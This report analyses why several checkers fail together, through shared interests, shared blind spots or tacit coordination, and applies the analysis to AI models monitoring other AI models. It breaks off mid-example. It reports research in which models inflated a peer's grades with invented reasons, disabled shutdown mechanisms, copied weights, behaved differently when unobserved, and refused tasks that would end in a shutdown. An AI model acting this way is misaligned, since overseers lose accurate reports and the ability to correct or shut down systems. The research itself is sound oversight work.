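# Shared interests, shared blind spots and tacit coordination: three ways in which several checkers fail together

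## In what different ways can several checkers all let the same error through?

Organisations that must avoid certain mistakes usually have more than one party look for them. A bank asks for two signatures on a large payment. A company pays an outside auditor to go over accounts that its own staff have already checked, and many software firms require a second programmer to read each change before it goes into a product. Each of these is a check, an arrangement in which one party can detect and report, or block, another party's bad action or error. The person, body or AI model that carries out the check is the checker, and the party it acts for is the principal. For a legislature, the principal is the voters; for an audit, the investors; for an AI system, the operator.

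People usually add checkers so that one will catch what another misses, but sometimes all of them let through a case they should have stopped. This is called a joint failure, and it can happen in at least three ways, which can look identical from outside but need different fixes. The checkers may want the same outcome, they may honestly make the same mistake, or each may go along with the verdict it expects from the others.

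### One flaw, two approvals

Suppose a company releases a software change only when two reviewers, Ines and Paul, have both approved it. One change has a security flaw that lets anyone who alters a number in a web address read another customer's records. The company, the principal in this example, would want the change stopped. Ines and Paul both approve it, and the flaw goes live.

In the first version of the story, both reviewers see the flaw. Both also collect a bonus if the release goes out by Friday, and any leak will come to light much later, when nobody remembers who approved what. So they pass it. They don't need to discuss it, because the bonus gives each of them enough reason to pass it. Checkers have a shared interest, in the sense used here, when they gain from the same outcome and that outcome is not the one the principal wants. Reviewers whose bonus depended on a year without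 leaks would not fit this definition, because the company wants that outcome too.

Even if there were no bonus and Ines and Paul both read every line with care, they would still miss the flaw. They took the same course, which taught them to look for malformed input but covered little about checking whether the person making a request has a right to the answer. They also run the same scanning tool, which has no rule for this kind of flaw. Ines and Paul have a shared blind spot, meaning that they try in good faith to find errors but tend to miss the same ones.

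The last and least familiar way is tacit coordination, in which checkers give matching verdicts without communicating because each expects the others to choose the same answer. Suppose each reviewer notices something odd about that number in the web address, but neither is sure what would happen if someone changed it. Raising it with a colleague is easy, but a reviewer who raises it alone has to hold up the release and defend a hunch in front of the whole team. Ines expects Paul to approve, because reviewers at this company nearly always do, so she approves. Paul reasons the same way about Ines. Neither benefits from the flaw, and either would have spoken up if the other had too.

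Tacit coordination differs from what economists call tacit collusion. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, use the latter term for firms that cooperate by watching and matching one another's moves without talking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise defines it as convergence from observing each other's actions. Firms that keep prices high this way profit at their customers' expense, so tacit collusion combines a shared interest with an unspoken way of acting on it. Ines and Paul, in the last version, have no profit to protect and have not seen each other's verdicts.

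### Three questions that separate the cases

The approval log looks the same whether the reviewers shared an interest, shared a blind spot or tacitly coordinated. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask what a reviewer would have done if one thing had been different.

The three cases differ in whether a checker would object if someone showed her the flaw. Suppose a colleague privately demonstrates the leak to Ines. If she had a blind spot, she objects at once, because she only needed to see the flaw. If she was after the bonus, she does nothing, because she already knew. If she was tacitly coordinating with Paul, she might or might not object. Firm evidence makes a lone objection easier to defend, but she had doubts before and kept them to herself. The demonstration has to be private because, with Paul in the room, Ines would also learn that he knows, which changes what she expects of him.

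*Would the reviewer object if paid to?* A reward for exposing real flaws will get the self-interested reviewer to object if it is larger than the bonus. It can also persuade the reviewer who was afraid of standing alone, if it outweighs the awkwardness. It won't help the reviewer who already reads every line and cannot see the problem. Only correct objections should earn the reward. Otherwise, Ines will object to everything and hit the flaw by accident.

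One way to tell the three failures apart is to ask whether a checker would object if it expected the others to object. Under tacit coordination it would, even if nothing else changed. A reviewer with a blind spot might reread the code but would still find nothing to object to. For a self-interested reviewer like Ines, the answer depends on the approval rule. If both approvals are required, Paul's objection blocks the change whatever she does, so she loses nothing by joining him and may do it for appearances. The question works better if a manager settles split votes, because her approval could then still get the release out, and with a bonus at stake she gives it.

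| | Someone shows her the flaw in private | Exposing the flaw pays | She expects the other to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Still approves | Objects, if the reward exceeds the bonus | Still approves, if her vote can matter |
| Shared blind spot | Objects | Still approves | Still approves |
| Tacit coordination | Uncertain | Objects, if the reward covers the cost of standing alone | Objects |

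No single column reliably distinguishes all three kinds of failure. A cash reward for reporting flaws prompts both the self-interested reviewer and the one who fears standing alone to speak up, so a company that tried only a reward would learn that its reviewers could see the flaw, but not why they had kept quiet.

A single checker can fail in more than one of these ways. A reviewer on a Friday bonus may at first ignore the flaws she sees, later stop looking for them, and after some years no longer notice them. Something similar happens to regulators. Idowu and colleagues describe "cognitive capture", in which long contact with an industry leads regulators to adopt its outlook without realizing it. Their apparent loyalty to the industry has by then become a blind spot, which rewarding them for objecting would no longer fully correct.

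### Agreement, independence and correlation

Two checkers would also both approve a sound change, so their agreement alone is not evidence of any of the three failures.

American antitrust law faces the same difficulty. In the US Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers accused the regional companies formed in the break-up of AT&T of conspiring to keep out new rivals and stay off one another's territory. Their complaint rested mainly on the companies' similar behaviour. The majority held that this was not enough for the suit to proceed. Parallel behaviour is consistent with a conspiracy, but equally consistent with firms that each recognise how much their profits depend on the others, or that act separately on "common perceptions of the market". Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected to dismissing the case before the plaintiffs could examine the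 companies' records, since the proof in such cases is largely in the hands of the accused. He did not claim that parallel conduct proved a conspiracy. Ines and Paul's matching approvals also don't prove that they colluded, and an outsider would have to look beyond the approvals to find out why they matched.

Error correlation is the degree to which checkers err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Two checkers err independently if knowing that one missed a flaw doesn't help you predict whether the other did. Suppose Ines and Paul each miss ten of every hundred flawed changes. If their errors are independent, Paul catches on average nine of the ten that Ines misses, and one gets past both. If they miss the same ten, all ten get past both, and the two together catch no more than either would alone. If Paul misses five of Ines's ten, five get past both, which is five times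 as many as chance would produce. Paul misses ten in a hundred in all three cases, so testing each reviewer separately cannot reveal the problem.

Error correlation measures how much of the expected protection is missing, but it does not identify the cause, because all three failures raise it. Keeping the reviewers apart does not guarantee independence either. In the second version of the story, Ines and Paul could work on different continents and still pass the same flaw.

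### Who has studied these failures

Research on the three developed in separate fields. Economists study shared interests in their work on collusion and on agents who serve themselves at a principal's expense. So do constitutional theorists such as James Madison, who argued for setting the ambitions of officeholders against one another. Reliability engineers study shared blind spots as common-mode or common-cause failure. Voting theorists study them too, since the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem about majorities assumes that voters err independently. Distributed computing, the branch of computer science that keeps a service running when some of its machines fail, also has a theory of shared failures. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) points out that this theory is about which sets of participants can fail together, instead of how many can fail. Game theorists study tacit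 coordination, beginning with Thomas Schelling's work on focal points, the answers that stand out to people who want to choose the same one.

A few authors have discussed two or three related failures together. After the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards around American nuclear plants, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could reduce security. One fault can disable several safeguards together (common-mode error), guards can leave the work to each other (social shirking), and people who feel well protected can take bigger risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons.

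Common-mode error includes the shared blind spot. Social shirking rests on the opposite expectation from tacit coordination, though the two can look alike at first. A guard who shirks counts on his colleague to catch the intruder, whereas Ines counts on Paul to approve the change. The guard would relax further if he learned that his colleague was alert, but Ines would object too if she learned that Paul was going to object.

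Among writing about AI, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full three-way division. It is a guide for organisations that run several AI agents under one management. (An agent here is a language model with tools and memory that carries out tasks with little supervision.) Three of its six failure modes are relevant to failed checks. "Monoculture collapse" is the shared blind spot. In the guide's example, a bank-fraud system has five agents, all adapted from one underlying model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misreads, all five agents pass it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. "Mixed motive dynamics" covers agents whose separate goals pull them away from the organisation's, which can lead to collusion. "Conformity bias" is close to tacit coordination,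 but it requires agents to hear each other's claims or see each other's votes, and Ines and Paul do neither. The guide's list is also broader than the division here, because it covers the ways a whole system of agents can go wrong, including failed checks.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates two of the three. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some had an incentive only to give a valid answer. Others had an incentive to give the same answer as an unseen partner of their own kind. Agreement in the first condition shows how alike the participants already are, and any increase in the second comes from trying to match. The models were more alike than people to begin with, and agreement rose in both groups when matching counted, to 72 per cent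 between copies of the same model and 31 per cent between people. Naming a city is very different from approving code, and two identical answers to such a question are not a shared error. Still, the experiment in effect puts the third test question in a laboratory setting, because expectations about the partner matter in only one of the conditions.

No author seems to have described all three failures together as ways for a check to fail, perhaps because writers in each field could assume that the other two don't occur. An economist who writes about collusion assumes that the parties can see what they are doing, and an engineer who writes about two pumps failing in the same flood doesn't need to consider motives.

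### AI models that check AI models

Groups of AI models now do a good deal of checking, and none of the three problems is easy to rule out in such groups. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, it is typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. In the technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm. They also report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

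Developers stack such monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that runs from probes of a model's internal activity, through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, to a human response. But *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor and the agent it reviews may share much of their training. The monitor may then make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent is pursuing an aim of its own, the monitor might share that too. For the purposes of a check, a model has an aim or interest if it reliably acts to bring about an outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

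Outside investigators also depend on AI checkers. When METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR used AI for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and was left unsure how far to trust one AI's report about another.

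*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examines systems for sorting computer-security alerts in which a human analyst sees a case only if the AI agents disagree about it. If the agents all make the same error, the analyst never sees the case, so the error removes human oversight rather than just weakening it, as it would if one model were grading another. Collusion between the agents would also keep cases from the analyst. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) cites work from this year by Shi and colleagues in which agents reviewing each other's work colluded although nobody had asked them to.

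## Why does a second checker add little when both want the same outcome?

If Ines and Paul both get a bonus when the release goes out on Friday, any number of extra reviewers with the same bonus would approve the flawed change too. Extra reviewers help only if at least one of them gains by objecting. The classic statement of this idea is in an argument about how to design a government.

### Branches and parties

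James Madison made the argument in *Federalist 51*, one of a series of essays from 1787 and 1788 urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. The Constitution divides power among a president, a Congress and the courts, and Madison wanted to stop any one of them from gradually taking over the others' powers. He thought the people in each branch needed both the legal power to resist and "personal motives" to use it, and so "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He therefore tied the officeholder's own interest to the rights of the office. A senator has a selfish reason to object if the president takes over the Senate's powers, because her own job becomes smaller. Madison also wanted the legislature to have no control over the pay of presidents and judges, because otherwise their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

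All this works only if officeholders care more about their own branch than about anything they share with people in the other branches. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that they usually don't. American politicians compete as members of parties. A senator from the president's party shares his voters, his donors and much of his programme, and she may lose the next election because of a scandal that hurts him. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, each has a reason to investigate and block the other. When one party holds both, the legal powers are unchanged but the motive to use them largely disappears. One party has held both more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's summary of the article, *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. Levinson and Pildes looked for ways to restore the motive, such as giving the minority party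 investigative powers, as some other democracies do.

Congress fails as a check when the president does something voters would want stopped and his allies there ignore it. A united government doesn't always mean the check has failed, because voters may have elected the party to carry out the programme that Congress is now passing.

Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects that the party-based account underrates conflict within parties. A president's own party can contain factions that want him to fail on some issue, and those factions can still check him. The basic point still holds, because a legislature checks a president when enough of its members gain by doing so, whether they belong to a rival party or to a rival wing of his own.

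### Two experts who lean the same way

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan mathematically model a decision maker who consults two experts. Both experts know the truth exactly, so neither has a blind spot, and anything she fails to learn is something they chose not to tell her.

Suppose a mayor has to decide what share of a budget to spend on repairing a bridge. The right share is somewhere between 0 and 1, and before she hears any advice, every value in that range is equally likely. Her loss is the square of the difference between the share she spends and the right share. Two experts advise her, the second after hearing the first, and neither can prove anything. Each expert wants her to spend a little more than the right share, and this extra is the expert's bias, *b*. An expert's loss is the square of the difference between the share she spends and the share that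 expert wants.

Take expert 1 alone first, with a bias of 1/40. If the mayor believed any exact figure he gave, he would always add 1/40 to it. She knows this, so exact figures are worthless to her. He can still tell her credibly which broad band the right amount falls in, because a lie would then have to move her a long way, often further than he wants. (Crawford and Sobel worked out this one-expert case in 1982.)

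The boundaries between bands must fall where the expert is indifferent between naming the band below and the band above. With a bias of 1/40, the most informative set of bands has boundaries at 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. The mayor spends the midpoint of the band the expert names. To check the first boundary, suppose the right amount is exactly 0.1, so the expert would like 0.125. Naming the bottom band gets him 0.05 and naming the next one gets him 0.2, and both are 0.075 away from what he wants. The bands widen towards the top because he is always tempted to name the next one up.

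Within a band of width *w*, the average squared error is *w*²/12, and the right amount falls in that band with probability *w*. The expected loss is therefore the sum of *w*³/12 over all the bands:

(0.1³ + 0.2³ + 0.3³ + 0.4³) / 12 = 0.1 / 12 ≈ 0.0083

Now add expert 2, whose bias is 1/9. He also wants to overspend, by more than four times as much. A game like this can have several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing what they do alone. In one equilibrium with both experts, the boundaries fall at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180. The bands are then 1, 21, 39 and 119 parts wide out of 180, and the loss is:

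(1³ + 21³ + 39³ + 119³) / (12 × 180³) = 1,753,740 / 69,984,000 ≈ 0.025

The mayor's loss is three times what it was with expert 1 alone. She still gets four bands, but the top one now covers about two thirds of the range.

| Who advises | Boundaries | Expected loss | Typical error (square root of the loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 alone | 5/18 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
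| Both, in the equilibrium above | 1/180, 22/180, 61/180 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Expert 1 alone | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0083 | 0.09 |

More advice can make things worse because expert 2 can overturn what expert 1 says. Suppose the right amount to spend is 0.35. Expert 1, the less biased of the two, wants 0.375, and expert 2 wants about 0.46. The nearest spending levels on offer are about 0.23, from the third band, and about 0.67, from the top one. Expert 1 much prefers 0.23, which is also closer to the right amount, but expert 2 prefers 0.67 because it is slightly closer to what he wants. If expert 1 names the third band, expert 2 contradicts him and the mayor spends 0.67.

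The mayor could avoid this by ignoring expert 2, which is also an equilibrium and brings her back to 0.0083. She cannot do better than that. Krishna and Morgan proved that when two experts are biased in the same direction, no equilibrium with both of them beats the best one with the less biased expert alone. The second expert would help only if he corrected the first one's exaggerations, and he does not want to correct them when they go in the direction he favours.

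The proof assumes that both experts know everything. In practice, a second inspector with the same bias could still add something if she had looked at a part of the bridge that the first never saw. It also matters whether the experts report in turn or at the same time. Krishna and Morgan found that even experts with the same bias can be brought to tell the truth if they report simultaneously.

### Experts who lean opposite ways

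If expert 2 instead wants to spend less than the right amount, each expert has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting both is then always better than consulting either one alone, unless both are so extreme that they would push for their own end of the scale almost regardless of the facts.

Suppose the right amount is 0.40, but expert 1 wants 0.45 and expert 2 wants 0.35. Expert 1 names a figure, and the mayor spends that amount if expert 2 agrees and 0.10 less if he objects. Expert 2 then objects exactly when the figure is above 0.40. If expert 1 says 0.42, for example, agreeing would leave expert 2 with 0.07 more than he wants, while objecting leaves him with 0.32, only 0.03 less than he wants. He therefore objects, and expert 1 gets 0.32 instead of the 0.40 he would have got by telling the truth.

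Expert 1 can get round this by saying 0.55, waiting for the objection, and letting the mayor cut the figure to 0.45, which is what Expert 1 wanted. People do the same when they pad a budget request because they expect a cut. Krishna and Morgan proved that, with one statement from each expert, no equilibrium reveals the whole truth in every case.

A round of rebuttal can close the gap. Let expert 2 answer with a figure of his own, and then let expert 1 either accept that figure or stand firm. If he accepts it, the mayor spends it. If he stands firm, she spends his original claim or expert 2's figure plus 0.10, whichever is larger. Away from the ends of the scale, this is enough to keep both experts honest:

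- *Expert 1 pads his claim to 0.55.* Expert 2 can answer 0.36. Standing firm would get expert 1 his 0.55, which is 0.10 more than he wants, and accepting leaves him 0.09 short. He accepts, and gets less than he would have by telling the truth.
- *Expert 1 exaggerates slightly and says 0.42.* Expert 2 answers with the true figure, 0.40. Standing firm now leads to 0.50, which is as far above expert 1's wish as 0.40 is below it, so the exaggeration has gained him nothing.
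- *Expert 1 tells the truth and expert 2 tries to undercut him with 0.38.* Expert 1 stands firm, the mayor spends 0.48, and expert 2 would have done better to agree.

Expert 1 therefore does best by saying 0.40, and expert 2 does best by agreeing, so the mayor learns the exact answer even though both experts wanted to mislead her.

The result depends on how the mayor would react to a dispute that never happens in equilibrium. Both experts have to predict her reaction correctly, and it has to be one she would find reasonable if the dispute did happen. Game theory puts few limits on what people may infer from events that weren't supposed to happen, and a real mayor may not draw the inferences the equilibrium requires. The finding that opposed experts are more informative than either one alone requires less of her than the finding that they can reveal everything.

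### Paying rivals to search

Krishna and Morgan's experts know the truth from the start, but most checkers have to find it, which takes effort that their employer can't easily observe. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked when it makes sense to pay two partisans to argue opposite sides instead of paying one neutral investigator to look at both.

In a simplified version of their model, a city can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. There may be good evidence for widening and, separately, good evidence for narrowing. If only one kind turns up, the city acts on it; otherwise, it leaves the road alone. Searching for either kind costs $1,000 of effort and succeeds one time in four. The city sees the evidence presented to it but not the effort behind it, and it can base its payments only on the final decision.

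Suppose the city hires one neutral investigator. If it pays him when the road stays as it is, he can earn the money by doing nothing, so it has to pay him when the road changes. Searching one side gives him a 25 per cent chance of payment. Searching both raises the chance to only 37.5 per cent, because if he finds both kinds of evidence, the road stays as it is and he isn't paid. The second search adds 12.5 percentage points, and to make that worth $1,000 the city must promise him $8,000. It then pays $3,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. Even at that price, an investigator who finds evidence for widening on his first search is better off stopping there. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no payment, however large, would get him to search both sides.

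Two advocates solve the problem. One earns a fee only if the city widens the road, and the other only if the city narrows it. When both search, each has a one-in-four chance of finding something and a three-in-four chance that the opponent finds nothing, so each wins 18.75 per cent of the time. A fee of about $5,333 covers each advocate's effort, and the city pays $2,000 on average for the same two searches.

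*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of research, considers fees that depend on both the information provided and the decision. It still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when the partisans act as advocates.

The drawback of using advocates is that an advocate for widening will keep any evidence against it to himself, so the city has to rely on his opponent to find it. If one advocate is much poorer or less skilled than the other, the city may hear only one side of the case. Ines and Paul's employer would have the same problem if it hired someone to attack each release but gave her only an afternoon.

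### What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

A checker can also start out with incentives opposed to those of the person being checked and then take a bribe. Tirole studied this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), using a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent whom the supervisor watches. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent would like to hide. She can't forge proof, but she can claim she found none. If the agent gains more from her silence than she would gain from reporting, the agent can secretly pay her enough to leave both of them better off than if she reported.

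To prevent bribery, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for a report as the agent would pay her to withhold it. Suppose a factory saves $500,000 a year by dumping its waste, and an inspector would earn a $20,000 bonus for exposing it. If the factory offers her $30,000 to stay silent, they both want the dumping kept secret. If part of any bribe has to be spent on hiding it, the principal can offer a smaller reward. Making side payments harder to arrange therefore makes honest supervision cheaper.

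In this setting a second checker does add something. If each inspector loses a $20,000 bonus by keeping quiet, the factory needs at least $40,000 to silence two, instead of $20,000 for one. That is still trivial next to $500,000, and the factory would stop trying only if it faced 25 such inspectors or a much larger bonus. But if the checkers share an interest from the start, like Ines and Paul with their Friday bonus, nobody has to pay them, and a twenty-fifth checker adds no more than the second.

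### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested these ideas in a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state's High Court had introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing, so the auditors were an added layer of checking. They visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

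The plants chose and paid their auditors. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client, and one known for leniency could expect to gain others. The rules included safeguards, but the plants still paid. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Duflo and colleagues concluded that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

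The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. These repeat visits were called backchecks.
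- In the second year, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the backchecks showed that 41 per cent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

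Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. But 39 per cent of the new auditors' readings for the same smoke particles were still just under the limit, compared with only 14 per cent of the backcheck readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new rules. The same firms, with the same training and equipment, reported differently depending on who paid them and who might check their work. This is hard to explain as a shared blind spot, because an auditor who couldn't measure pollution properly would have failed at both kinds of plant. It is also evidence against a view that Duflo and colleagues take from the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors, that auditors close to their clients find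 it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

Six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The number of plants within the legal limits barely changed. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the strongest incentive to cut pollution because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

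Because the four changes came as a package, the trial can't show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution had been gradually falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, partly for Tirole's reason. An auditor who was only paid more could still take a side payment. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with backchecks.

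The new system was also milder than the arrangement in *Advocates*, because it paid auditors more for being right rather than for finding violations. This was enough to set the auditor's interest against the plant's whenever the plant was over the limit, but gave auditors no reason to invent violations at clean plants.

### AI models that protect the model they are grading

In this report, a model has an interest in an outcome if it reliably acts to bring that outcome about. AI models can therefore share interests even though no one pays them to approve each other's work. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues report that leading models often act to keep another model from being shut down without being asked to.

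In the experiments, a model worked as a "critic" at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its job in some tasks was to grade another AI model, the peer, and in others to manage files on a server that held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In every case, doing the job faithfully would lead to the peer's shutdown. The critic also came across a record of its past dealings with the peer, which described a trusted partner, a mixed relationship or an uncooperative one.

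The grading tasks are the closest to an ordinary check. In one task described in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication by a different team, the critic summarised a year of the peer's financial results and graded them from A to C. The results showed steady losses, which called for a C under the company's guidelines, and a C meant shutdown. In another, the critic marked 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark with a pass mark, and the researchers had chosen answers that should make the peer fail. Models inflated the grades in both kinds of task. Kahn (2026), reporting on the study in the *Fortune* article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes what some of them wrote in a scratchpad they believed nobody would read. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro made up technical reasons for marking wrong answers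 as right, and wrote that this would lift the peer above the threshold.

All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, protected peers in some way. The highest rates come from the most extreme combinations of model, behaviour and relationship. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent. These best-known results don't involve grading, so they don't show how often models inflate grades. Models protected cooperative peers more, but they also gave uncooperative ones some protection.

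Some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and inflated scores when they thought nobody was. A grader that only misjudged the work would make the same mistakes either way.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused openly to carry out a task that would end in a shutdown, called the shutdown unethical, and in some cases asked that the peer be allowed to appeal. This gets in an operator's way, but the operator at least knows that the check hasn't been done, whereas an inflated grade looks just like a real one.

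The replication covered five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but it reproduced the size less well. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash were off by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup, their results also differed from the published ones, possibly because Google had altered the model in the meantime. All eight original models now have successors, so the exact rates matter less than whether the tendency persists. The replication found it in one newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

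The replication team also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI, which counts against the idea that AI models are loyal to their own kind. They seem more like an examiner who is reluctant to fail a student who would lose a scholarship. Either motive would bias a checker toward a pass, and a second checker with the same bias would give a pass too.

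Critics can object that the models were role-playing. On this view, a model trained on a lot of fiction reads about a trusted partner facing deletion and writes what a loyal character would do. The company name, OpenBrain, might be a cue, because the leading AI company has the same name in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. The paper's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns picked up from training data, a rule against causing harm that the models apply too broadly, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026), a blog post on the study, also notes that the behaviour does not imply friendship between models.

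Earlier work partly supports the objection. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers re-examined experiments in which models had schemed to save themselves from shutdown. Much of the scheming came from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, and without that language it dropped to almost nothing. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3.1 Pro also still frequently copied the peer's weights when her team ran the file-handling scenarios in two software tools that companies use to build AI agents, although the scenarios themselves were still invented.

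Another result makes simple confusion unlikely. The replication team had a model classify the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the transcripts with misbehaviour, Kimi identified a conflict between its action and its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. It could still have been role-playing, since a character in a story can know that it is breaking the rules.

An inflated grade is equally untrustworthy whether the model inflated it out of loyalty or because it was playing a part, but the cause matters for predicting when it will happen again. If the models are responding to a story about a partner in danger, a grader that knows nothing about the peer's history or the consequences of a low score should grade normally. If they are more generally averse to causing a shutdown, they may look for the consequences themselves. Choosing a grader from another developer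 would then offer little protection, since models from all six developers showed the same tendency.

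## Why do honest checkers who work apart miss the same errors?

Without the Friday bonus, Ines and Paul have no reason to approve the code despite its flaw. The company can also put them in separate offices and forbid them to discuss the code until both have voted. Even then, their remaining mistakes can be related. In the 1980s, engineers who tried to make software safer by having several people write the same program learned that they had been wrong to expect unrelated mistakes.

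### Condorcet's jury theorem

The hope behind such schemes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who studied majority votes on yes-or-no questions in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters err independently, and each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The larger group gets a question wrong only if at least 51 people err on it, and on average only about 40 do.

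When voters are not independent, a majority may be no more accurate than a single voter. If 101 voters all take their answer from the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and use weaker assumptions to prove a more modest theorem, that large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

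Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argued that voters' independence and competence (being right more than half the time) are hard to defend together. On a single question, voters who don't confer may well err independently, but the evidence might mislead most of them, so nobody can assume they are competent. Over many questions, they may be right more often than not, but then one voter's mistake suggests that the evidence on that question was misleading and that the others probably got it wrong too.

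### Uneven difficulty is enough

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program from the same requirements, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on only one input in a million.

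Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others. Their model applies to reviewers as well as programs. Let *x* be a case that a checker ought to stop, and let θ(*x*) be the probability that a checker picked at random from everyone the company might have hired would miss it. Now assume the best separation anyone could ask for, so that on any given case, Ines's verdict has no bearing on Paul's. They then both miss *x* with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). The company doesn't know which cases will come up, so what matters to it is the average over all of them, which mathematicians write as E:

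P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

(E[θ])² is what you get by multiplying the two checkers' miss rates. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. In any realistic job some cases are harder than others, so two checkers who have never met will miss the same cases more often than they would by chance.

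Suppose 90 per cent of flawed changes are easy to catch, and a reviewer misses each one with probability 0.01. The other 10 per cent are hard to catch, like the flaw in the web address, and a reviewer misses each one with probability 0.5.

- One reviewer misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 of all flawed changes.
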